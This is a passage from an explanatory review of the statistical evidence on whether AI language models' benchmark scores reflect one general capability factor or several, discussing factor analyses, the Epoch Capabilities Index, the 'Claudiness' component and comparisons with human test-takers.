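| Variance explained by the general factor | 85% | 66% |
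| Other factors | none | one narrower factor, plus three correlated pairs of tests |

In the preprint, Ilić started with 60 tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 57 of which were MMLU subjects. Guessing earns about 25 percent on most of them, so Ilić kept only the tests on which at least 80 percent of the AI models scored 26 percent or more. Loadings on the single factor ranged from 0.57 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether an AI model repeats common misconceptions, to 0.98 for the MMLU marketing test. Ilić then repeated the analysis on 88 AI models and 10 tests from GLUE, an older language-understanding leaderboard, and again found an average correlation of 0.84 and a factor explaining 85 percent of the variance.

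This second result is the best evidence in the preprint, because the two leaderboards have no tests in common. Ilić also drew two separate sets of ten tests at random, computed a general factor from each, and repeated this 100 times. The two factors correlated at 0.99 on average, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all the tests were subjects from the same multiple-choice exam, MMLU.

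In the preprint, Ilić also made a judgement call in settling on a single factor. Parallel analysis of the larger leaderboard indicated two factors, but Ilić rejected the second because it correlated at 0.8 with the first, had TruthfulQA as its only main test, and raised the variance explained only from 85.4 to 87 percent.

#### The published version

Ilić and Gignac chose their 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities. The four were reasoning, mathematical knowledge, subject knowledge, and reading and writing. They expected a factor for each ability, with a general factor above them. They dropped that model because it gave two of the four factors negative variances, which are impossible.

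Ilić and Gignac then tested a single-factor model, which had a Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) of 0.814. The TLI resembles the CFI and has the same usual threshold, but it penalises extra parameters more heavily. A two-factor model reached only 0.870 and looked unstable. Only the bifactor model, which adds a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, fit well enough, with a TLI of 0.977. Its RMSEA of 0.089 exceeded the paper's limit of 0.08, but the researchers accepted the model because the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations was only 0.025.

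All 12 tests loaded on the general factor, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96 and a mean of 0.81. A composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions had the highest loading. Loadings on the narrower factor averaged 0.50. For supporters of a general ability, this is better evidence than a single-factor fit would have been, because the general factor remained much stronger than the narrower one when the model included both. But Ilić and Gignac adjusted this model to fit the same data after their original hypothesis had failed, so it still needs a test on new data.

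Only roughly half of the drop from 85 to 66 percent reflects weaker correlations in the second study. With 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, a first principal component would capture about 75 percent of the variance. The rest of the drop comes from the method, since a bifactor model assigns some of the shared variance to the narrower factor.

#### Omega hierarchical

Ilić and Gignac also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94, compared with values in the mid to high 0.80s for people. Suppose a researcher standardises an AI model's 12 scores and adds them up. Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in that total that comes from the general factor:

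ω_h = (sum of the general loadings)² / (variance of the total score)

Omega hierarchical, the share of variance in the total score that comes from the general factor, can be much higher than the 66 percent for a typical single test, because the general part of every test pushes the total in the same direction while the other parts tend to cancel out. If 12 tests each had a loading of 0.81 on the general factor and nothing else in common, the general factor would contribute (12 × 0.81)², or about 94.5, to the variance of the total. Everything else would contribute about 4.1, so omega hierarchical would be 0.96.

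Real tests also share narrower factors, which don't cancel out so easily. Ilić and Gignac's published correlations imply a variance of about 108 for the total, and 94.5/108 is 0.87. The reported 0.94 therefore probably comes from a different weighting or a variant of the formula. This affects the comparison with people because 0.87 is within the human range. With either value, a simple total mostly measures what the tests have in common. That can be true even when one factor isn't enough, as in this study.

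#### Ability, intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement (in psychology, what someone has learned). Their main reason is that intelligence tests need unfamiliar problems, and it is hard to know which problems are unfamiliar to a model trained on an enormous amount of text. They also had no good test of reasoning that didn't depend on mathematics or language.

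Ilić and Gignac discuss a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions. He proposed that experts write a new battery of IQ tests for computers. At the first level, programmers could add data and algorithms after the tests were written, while at the second the computer could use only what it already had. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models partly meet the second condition, because developers know they shouldn't train on the benchmarks. They add that AI models still often fail to apply what they have learned to new tasks.

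A supporter of the one-factor view can accept the word "achievement" without giving up much. An AI model that has learned more of everything would still be generally better, and one number would still describe how much better. The choice of word matters more for predicting performance on tasks unlike anything in training.

### Newer AI models

Most of the AI models in Ilić's studies were small and freely downloadable, and many of the tests are now so easy that they no longer separate the best systems. Later studies still find the factor, even though AI models have improved and specialised.

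*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of their developers. Parallel analysis of 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks indicated one factor, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. If nothing else connected the benchmarks, any two would correlate at 0.58 or more.

The paper treats this result as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. To measure something else, it adapts three tests from neuropsychology:

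- completing a pattern with a missing piece (Raven's matrices)
- searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search
- sorting cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning

Across ten AI models, the combined score on these tests nevertheless correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. A general ability would produce such a correlation, and the tests weren't designed to agree with the benchmarks. But with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. Scores on one part of the new battery, the image version of Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average.

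*One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyses a recent set of leading AI models. The first component captures 79.4 percent of the variance, and more when ranks or logits replace raw scores. Parallel analysis again retains one factor, but it could easily have missed a modest second one because the first eigenvalue is so large (9.53 out of a total of about 12).

A positive manifold can also include very weak correlations. Krakauer found that all 15 correlations among six major benchmarks were positive, but the correlation between the coding benchmark HumanEval and the harder knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro was only 0.04. That correlation meets the formal criterion but doesn't support the idea that the two benchmarks measure the same ability.

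### Correlations across subjects

A high average correlation could mean that a table contains several versions of the same benchmark. Epoch AI addressed this by sorting 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.73 over all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So an AI model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark. If the benchmarks measured largely separate skills, the gap between same-category and different-category correlations should be much wider.

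Epoch used rank correlations, which compare only the order of the AI models, so curved relations between scores don't distort them. But some of the individual correlations are very uncertain, because Epoch required only five AI models in common for each pair of benchmarks. Two unrelated rankings of five AI models would correlate at 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. The median over about a hundred pairs is much more reliable than any single correlation.

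Epoch itself raises the more serious problem that release dates inflate the correlations between benchmarks that cover a long period. METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, has results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Epoch warns that within such a short period, models might rank differently on different benchmarks.

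Pooling old and new AI models raises both correlations in the comparison between categories and, since neither can exceed 1, tends to narrow the gap between them. The small difference between 0.68 and 0.79 could therefore be partly due to the models' different release dates.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one number describes an AI model well, it should be possible to calculate that number from whichever benchmarks the AI model happens to have taken. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out to do this. They wanted to compare AI models across several years, which no single benchmark allows, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old AI models. Their formula is:

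score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of AI model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns a logit back into a number between 0 and 1. This is the two-parameter logistic model with a whole benchmark in place of a task.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, covering just under a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a sentence-completion benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

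#### How well one number works

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula accounted for 81 percent of the variation in scores on average. The results didn't depend much on which benchmarks were included. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year in the full data, and when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, 95 percent of the estimates of this rate fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

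They also checked whether developers' attention to well-known benchmarks distorted the scale, by comparing capability estimates from benchmarks that major developers report with estimates from benchmarks that those developers don't report. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced a difference that large. This is some evidence against the idea that tuning for famous benchmarks creates the factor, but the comparison would miss tuning that also improves scores on similar, less famous benchmarks.

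The most persuasive test compared capability with a measure from outside the benchmark data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Capability accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. Combining benchmarks therefore captured something that most single benchmarks measured less well. Capability and time horizon both rise steadily with release date, which accounts for part of the fit. The test also can't be repeated with the current index, because METR's time horizons are now one of its inputs.

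The errors also had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and worse on GeoBench, an image-based geography benchmark. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. When Epoch ran a principal component analysis on nearly the same data, the second component showed a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number doesn't fully capture capability and say they used one for simplicity.

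#### The current index

Epoch turned this method into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results arrive. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now combines 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 AI models released since 2023. Before fitting, Epoch rescales scores so that guessing earns zero. If an AI model has several results on a benchmark, for instance with different amounts of reasoning, Epoch uses the highest. Each AI model needs at least four scores to be included.

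Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two scores have no margin of error by definition, and every other AI model's margin of error applies to its position relative to them.

A benchmark's slope determines how much a model's score should change when it gains a few points on the index. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should improve from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it should improve from 25 to 72 percent.

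The Bayesian fit allows only positive slopes, so the index assumes a general factor. Evidence for that factor therefore has to come from the correlations and from how accurate the predictions are.

#### Who uses it

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic (2026) used an internal version of the index to help judge whether AI had begun to automate AI research. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that this version follows Epoch's method but adds Anthropic's own benchmarks. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, reports that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analyst places the break in the trend, and that Anthropic attributed the speedup to advances by human researchers.

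Epoch also publishes versions of its general index for single fields. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend on the cybersecurity version. These versions use the same scale as the general index, so a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. They are useful only because models have strengths and weaknesses that the general score leaves out.

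### Does the scale have a unit?

Critics can accept everything so far and still object that a fitted ability has no natural unit, so ten points on a capability index may not represent the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. The arbitrary choice of 130 and 150 is a minor part of this, since Celsius and Fahrenheit also have arbitrary zeros and degrees. The spacing is a bigger problem, because a researcher could stretch the upper part of the scale and bend every benchmark's curve to compensate without changing any predicted scores.

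The spacing therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve places scores of 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent at equal distances. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the step from 88 to 95 percent would be less than a third the size of the step from 50 to 73. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes and found that they fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent. In the full data the two scales differ by less than this example suggests, because an AI model that scores near the top of one benchmark usually scores in the middle of another.

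The best reply is that the existence of a general factor depends on whether different benchmarks put AI models in roughly the same order, not on the unit, and stretching the scale doesn't change the order. Epoch's correlations use only ranks, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

A second reply is that researchers can link the scale to quantities that have units. Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts each index value into expected scores on individual benchmarks. In the original fit, a gain of 0.19 units of capability corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Such links make the index easier to interpret, but they don't reveal the true spacing between its values. Equal steps on the index correspond to repeated doublings of the time horizon, so progress that looks steady on the index looks exponential when measured by time horizon.

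Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, meaning that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. It also says that other things people care about need not be linear in the index. Treating the index as linear is a reasonable convention, but the benchmark data alone can't confirm it. Claims about which AI model is more capable are much better supported than claims about how much faster progress has become, including the estimates of acceleration in Anthropic's system card.

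### What the evidence establishes

The evidence supports the claim that one number per AI model captures most of the variation in benchmark scores. This holds in large and small samples and on old and new benchmarks, and the number predicted an outside measure better than most single benchmarks did. The main qualifications are that the benchmarks are mostly text-based and the samples mix AI models of very different ages.

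Even the studies that supporters cite contain evidence against the reproduction claim. Ilić and Gignac rejected a single factor, and the errors in Ho and colleagues' fit vary with the AI model's developer, which chance wouldn't explain. Supporters can still argue that the general factor is much larger than anything else in the data.

None of these studies tested the causal claim by changing one ability and measuring the effect on the others. A single underlying ability would explain the results, and its supporters can fairly call it the simplest explanation. But the results are equally compatible with separate skills that improve together as developers' budgets grow.

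## The case for several factors

Researchers who think AI models have several abilities accept that benchmark scores are positively correlated, but point to results that a single factor leaves unexplained. For example, they cite the Claude models that did better on software repair and worse on geography than Ho and colleagues predicted. A leftover pattern is evidence for a second ability only if it is larger than chance would produce and reflects something the AI models can do. Differences in benchmark difficulty, release dates and missing scores can also produce such patterns.

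### Three factors from 29 AI models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, made an early attempt to count the abilities of language models. They took the scores of 29 AI models on 27 benchmarks from HELM, a large public collection. The average correlation was 0.56. A procedure that weighs fit against simplicity suggested three factors, which together explained 82 percent of the variance:

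- comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage or summarising a news article
- core language modelling, meaning how well an AI model predicts the next piece of ordinary English text
- reasoning, such as mathematics problems and abstract pattern puzzles

The analysis allowed the factors to correlate. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22.

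The study's best evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, extra training that teaches an AI model to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). The sample also included plain GPT-3 models and instruction-tuned versions of the same sizes. In the three smaller sizes, the tuned version scored between 1.1 and 3.5 standard deviations lower on language modelling, slightly higher on comprehension, and about the same on reasoning. In the largest size, the tuned version scored no lower on language modelling and more than three standard deviations higher on reasoning.

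A single ability can't rise and fall at the same time, so these comparisons are closer to an experiment than any of the evidence for one factor. But predicting ordinary text is an unusual measure, because instruction tuning deliberately trains an AI model to do something else. Excluding that measure leaves the study with only two factors, which correlate at 0.51.

#### What so small a sample can show

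Burnell and colleagues had to estimate 351 correlations among 27 benchmarks from 29 AI models. The three-factor structure fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, both far outside the usual limits. Small samples make both indices look worse, so the poor fit doesn't rule out three factors. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, also found three factors and grouped the benchmarks in almost the same way. Because it used the same 29 models, it checked the method but didn't replicate the result.

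A few unusual AI models strongly influence the published factor scores. Two versions of the largest InstructGPT model score 3.58 and 3.11 standard deviations above average on reasoning, while the next-highest AI model scores 1.04. Those two versions account for 78 percent of the variance in reasoning scores. On language modelling, the smallest InstructGPT model alone accounts for 56 percent of the variance. A different set of 29 AI models could therefore easily have produced different factors. Burnell and colleagues call for replication in a larger sample.

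### Eight skills and their names

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, used a larger and more varied table. They ran 60 AI models on 44 benchmarks, with three wordings of the instructions for each, and found eight factors, which they call skills:

1. general language understanding
2. fine-grained entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias
3. long-document comprehension
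4. truthful writing that follows instructions
5. specialist knowledge
6. social and ethical judgement
7. precision and fidelity to a source
8. graduate-level reasoning

Maimon and colleagues combined two conventions to choose the number of factors. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, and a second threshold required the factors to explain 85 percent of the variance. Unlike parallel analysis, neither convention compares the eigenvalues with those from random data. Even if the 44 benchmarks were unrelated, chance correlations in the scores of 60 AI models would produce about 18 eigenvalues above 1. Eight may be a useful number of factors, but these rules can't show that there are eight abilities, and Maimon and colleagues say they don't claim a single correct number.

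To name the factors, the researchers gave AI models descriptions of the benchmarks with the highest loadings, asked them to suggest a skill for each factor, and refined the suggestions. They report that differently worded requests led to the same interpretations, but some names still fit loosely. The highest loading on "social and ethical judgement" is only 0.38, so that factor explains at most about 14 percent of the variance in any benchmark.

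Several benchmarks appear in both studies, which gives a rough test of whether the factors replicate:

| Benchmark | Main factors in Burnell and colleagues (loading) | Main factors in Maimon and colleagues (loading) |
|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | Comprehension (0.91) | Long-document comprehension (0.86) |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Comprehension (0.72) | Specialist knowledge (0.84) |
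| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Reasoning (0.96) | Specialist knowledge (0.46), precision (0.39) |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Reasoning (0.64), comprehension (0.45) | Entailment and bias (0.64) |
| BLiMP (grammar) | Language modelling (0.80) | Entailment and bias (0.57) |

The two studies agree about summarising but little else. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since they used different AI models and methods. But if the factors were basic abilities of language models, both studies should usually group a given benchmark with a similar set of others.

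#### How stable the skills are

Maimon and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing a random 30 percent of the AI models, and again after removing each benchmark in turn. They measured the change as an angle, where 0 degrees means the factors span the same space and 90 degrees means they have nothing in common. Removing AI models moved the factors by less than 14 degrees, and removing a benchmark moved them by at most 2.4 degrees. Changing the number of factors had larger effects. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, while with nine or ten, the original eight remained but rotated by up to 26 degrees.

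These tests show that the pattern doesn't depend on any particular benchmark or on most of the AI models, but not that each factor is a skill, because a side effect of the test format would be just as stable. The paper notes that benchmarks with fixed answer options mostly load on three of the factors and those with written answers on three others. Another AI model graded the written answers, so its grading biases may have contributed to the pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also 5.2 standard deviations above average on the truthful writing factor, so it accounts for almost half of that factor's variance.

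The eight factors fit newer AI models less well. When Maimon and colleagues fitted the factors to the 48 older AI models and used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones, the average squared error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. The average of the eight skill scores also tracked human preferences less closely than a plain average of the benchmark scores. Across 13 AI models, the skill average correlated at 0.73 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two AI models, while the benchmark average correlated at about 0.86.

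### Claude and the second component

Researchers can also look for further abilities by removing the first principal component and checking whether any pattern remains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* does this with the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, covering benchmarks created since 2023 and AI models with at least eight scores.

The first component captured about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. Parallel analysis put the second component right at the borderline and the rest at the level of noise. The benchmarks with the largest weights on the second component were:

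| Benchmark | What AI models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall, from a picture | −0.28 |
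| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

This component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models. Models with high scores are better at long computer tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general ability would suggest. The five models with the lowest scores were all from OpenAI, so the component could equally have been named after OpenAI.

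#### How the gaps were filled

Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so Epoch AI filled in missing scores by nearest-neighbour imputation. For each missing score, this method averages the results of the five most similar AI models that have a score on the benchmark, giving more similar models more weight. The calculation used logits instead of percentages.

Imputation can hide real differences between AI models. If a model is unusually bad at video but nobody has tested it on video, it gets a score typical of its neighbours, and the analysis misses the weakness. This tends to favour patterns that are already strong in the table, including the first component. But imputation can also strengthen a family pattern. A Claude model's nearest neighbours are likely to include other Claude models, so imputation fills its gaps with the family's profile. For parallel analysis to set a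 fair threshold, the random data would need the same gaps and the same imputation. These details could decide whether a borderline component passes.

The component does fit what the public knows about Anthropic's priorities. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, with a "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each ability separately and do so because customers want them all. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, where a model works through long programming tasks by itself, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world.

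### Is the second dimension an ability?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found a second dimension in a much broader table. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, or 23.3 percent of the table's possible entries. They concluded that two numbers per model largely determine its scores.

Their main evidence is a rank sweep, in which they hid some of the scores and predicted them with tables of increasing rank. They used Soft-Impute, which fills the gaps with initial guesses, finds the closest table of the chosen rank, replaces the guesses with that table's values, and repeats until the values settle. The prediction error was lowest at rank 2, for both percentages and logits, and rose at higher ranks.

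The evidence for a minimum at rank 2 is not very strong, however. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the 17 newest AI models and predicted each one's results from older models and some of its own results, rank 2 still did best on logits, but ranks 1 to 3 were too close to separate on percentages. In the same paper, non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative values in its factors, did best with rank 1, and probabilistic matrix factorisation did best with rank 3 or 5. The paper's final predictor adds an average level for each AI model to its two factors, so it uses three numbers per AI model.

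The second piece of evidence avoids missing data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked out blocks of the table with no gaps and calculated their principal components:

| Benchmarks | AI models | First component | First two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

Two components together explain more than 90 percent of the variance in every block, but in the block with the most AI models, the first component alone explains that much. The blocks with more benchmarks contain very few AI models. After centring, six AI models can differ in at most five independent ways, so the first two components would explain at least 40 percent of the variance in any data. The table therefore gives clearer evidence of a strong first component than of a second.

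All 133 benchmarks load on the first component with the same sign. The loadings range from 0.042 to 0.097, and would all be 0.087 if every benchmark counted equally. These figures come from the completed table, in which Soft-Impute filled in more than three quarters of the entries. In the published scores alone, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlate positively with the AI models' positions on the first component. Such consistency across so varied a set of benchmarks is strong evidence for a general factor.

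#### Leftover difficulty

Zeng and Papailiopoulos subtracted each benchmark's average score so that difficulty alone would not add a second dimension. But they could calculate each average only from the AI models with a published score on that benchmark. Developers often report scores for new models on different benchmarks than they used for older models, so the averages come from different groups of models.

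Suppose three AI models have abilities −1, 0 and 1, and the logit of the score on each of two benchmarks equals the ability. The two weaker AI models took the old benchmark, with an average of −0.5, and the two stronger ones took the new benchmark, with an average of 0.5. Subtracting those averages from the full table, including the scores nobody measured, gives:

| Ability | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
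|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The rows are not multiples of one another, so the table has rank 2 even though a single ability produced it. The second pattern is a remainder of 0.5 on the old benchmark and −0.5 on the new one for every AI model. In a table with many gaps, a second factor can improve predictions partly by correcting constant errors like these.

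This can't happen in the blocks without gaps, but the curved relation between scores on easy and hard benchmarks can affect those too. A second component then appears because one straight line can't follow the curve. This component typically puts AI models of middling ability at one end and both the weakest and the strongest at the other.

The paper's second component shows signs of this. The five AI models at one end are Llama 4 Maverick and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1, none of them among the strongest in the table. The five at the other end are four small, weak models and GPT-5.4, which has one of the highest scores on the first component. The benchmarks also divide partly by age, with older coding benchmarks such as MBPP+ and BigCodeBench at the first end and two mathematics competitions from 2026 at the second.

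Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret the second component as a lean towards particular domains, with coding and long documents at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. They also mention task preparation, meaning how much an AI model has trained on the kind of work a benchmark tests. One of their experiments counts against a division by subject. For each of 43 benchmarks, they hid all the others in the same category, and the prediction error did not change significantly, but hiding the most closely correlated benchmarks increased it. So the table probably contains more than one dimension, but the second may mix coding skill, the Claude family's profile, release dates and leftover difficulty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe rank 2 as a property of the current data that later AI models could change.

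### When people take the same tests

A single scale fails most clearly when human scores are compared with those of AI models. The visual puzzles of ARC-AGI are easy for most people, and science and engineering graduates score about 98 percent on them. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four answer options, and highly skilled people from other fields score about 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Many AI models have instead done well on GPQA Diamond and poorly on ARC-AGI.

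A single ability can't produce both patterns if more ability never lowers a score. Suppose an AI model scores 80 percent on GPQA Diamond and 30 percent on ARC-AGI. If the graduates had more ability than this model, they should score at least 80 percent on GPQA Diamond, but they score lower. If they had less, they should score at most 30 percent on ARC-AGI, but they score higher. Changing the difficulties or slopes of the benchmarks can't remove this contradiction.

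In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch extended its index to four abilities, or axes. They included nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Their formula for the expected score is:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θs are the test-taker's four abilities, the a's are the benchmark's loadings on them, d is its difficulty, and c is the score from guessing. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

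- fluid intelligence (ARC-AGI and VPCT)
- scientific knowledge and reasoning (chemistry and biology questions, GPQA and FrontierMath)
- agentic capabilities (long software and office tasks)
- legacy question answering (older benchmarks such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ)

They compared this index with a single-axis version by estimating how well each would predict a score left out of the fit. For each version, they added up the logarithms of the probability densities it gave to the left-out scores. The four-axis version outperformed the one-axis version by about 1,000 units, with a standard error of 33, and the three-axis version by 191.

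This is strong evidence against a single scale for people and AI models together, but weaker evidence against one for AI models alone, since part of the gain must come from the human scores that no single scale can fit. The index also treats each reasoning setting of an AI model as a separate test-taker. When the researchers leave out one setting's score, results from a nearly identical setting often remain, and these can help predict the missing score more with four axes than with one.

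#### Assumptions that settled the axes

Only 6 percent of the cells contain scores, about six per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the same analysis produced two different sets of axes. The researchers then constrained the analysis so that experts rated at least as high as skilled generalists on every axis, and committees at least as high as their members. The results still varied between runs until the researchers added a milder assumption, that each new release in a family of AI models tends to improve on the last.

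Both assumptions are reasonable, and adding them improved the predictions by 107 units. But they make the four axes partly a product of the researchers' expectations. The assumption about releases encourages abilities to rise together over time, so the index can't provide independent evidence of why they do. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small AI models differently, mostly on the agentic axis, while fitting the scores equally well.

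The legacy axis may reflect when AI models were released more than a distinct ability. The benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results for AI models released after mid-2024, so the positions of recent AI models on that axis come largely from the factor analysis's assumptions. This doesn't affect the argument from ARC-AGI and GPQA, which doesn't rely on factor analysis.

### Different descriptions of the same correlations

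Part of the disagreement about one factor or several concerns how to describe the results. Imagine a battery of mathematics and coding benchmarks in which any two benchmarks on the same subject correlate at 0.80 and any two on different subjects correlate at 0.48. All three of these descriptions reproduce both figures, apart from rounding:

| Description | Loadings of mathematics benchmarks | Loadings of coding benchmarks | Correlation between the factors |
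|---|---|---|---|
| A general ability and a lean towards mathematics | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.80 and −0.40 | 0 |
| Two uncorrelated skills | 0.85 and 0.28 | 0.28 and 0.85 | 0 |
| Two correlated skills | 0.89 and 0 | 0 and 0.89 | 0.60 |

In the first description, two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.80² + 0.40² = 0.80, and a mathematics and a coding benchmark correlate at 0.80² − 0.40² = 0.48. Turning the two factors by 45 degrees gives the second description, and allowing them to correlate gives the third. Statisticians call both changes rotations, and neither affects the fit.

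Maimon and colleagues used varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and makes each load strongly on a few benchmarks and weakly on the rest. A general factor loads on every benchmark, so varimax tends to split it among the other factors. Their eight skills are therefore compatible with a strong general factor. Principal component analysis tends to do the reverse, because its first component captures as much variance as possible. When all the benchmarks correlate positively, it usually produces a general factor followed by contrasts such as "Claudiness".

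A general factor can also account for correlations between skills. Burnell and colleagues found correlations of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling. A general ability with loadings of 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling would produce the same correlations, because multiplying the loadings for any two skills gives the correlation between them. Researchers can therefore describe the same data as three related abilities or as a general ability with three branches. The general ability in this example is indistinguishable from comprehension, so calling it "general" is an interpretation.

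The correlations among three skills can't test whether a single general factor explains them, because the model has three loadings to adjust to match three correlations. With more skills, the model can fail to fit. Four skills, for example, have six correlations, and the model has only four loadings to match them.

The correlations can show how many dimensions are needed, but not which rotation to choose. A single factor can't reproduce the imaginary battery, because correlations of 0.80 within both subjects would require correlations of 0.80 between them as well. Finding out which of the three descriptions matches the causes would take an intervention, such as training on mathematics alone.

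## The case that the factor shows no common ability

Sceptics argue that a general factor can be large, and can fit the correlations perfectly, even if no single ability lies behind it.

### What positive correlations guarantee

When every pair of tests correlates positively, some weighted sum of the tests always correlates positively with each of them. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay about human intelligence testing, illustrates this with ten attributes of car models. The leading factor rises with price, weight and horsepower and falls with fuel economy. It summarizes a car's size well, but it is only a weighted sum of the measurements and doesn't explain them.

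The essay also reports a simulation with 1,000 random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. A single factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Random correlations can therefore produce a share within the human range of 40 to 60 percent, as long as they are all positive. The figures for AI models are too high to explain this way. Krakauer found 90 percent on five benchmarks, which is more than five standard deviations above the random average. A sceptic needs a mechanism that produces strong correlations without a common ability, and psychologists have proposed several.

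### Thomson's overlapping samples

Spearman had argued that if each narrower factor affected only a few tests, those tests would correlate highly with one another and hardly at all with the rest. The orderly correlations he found therefore seemed to require a factor common to every test. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, replied that Spearman had overlooked narrower factors that overlap, so that a test can share some of its factors with a second test and others with a third.

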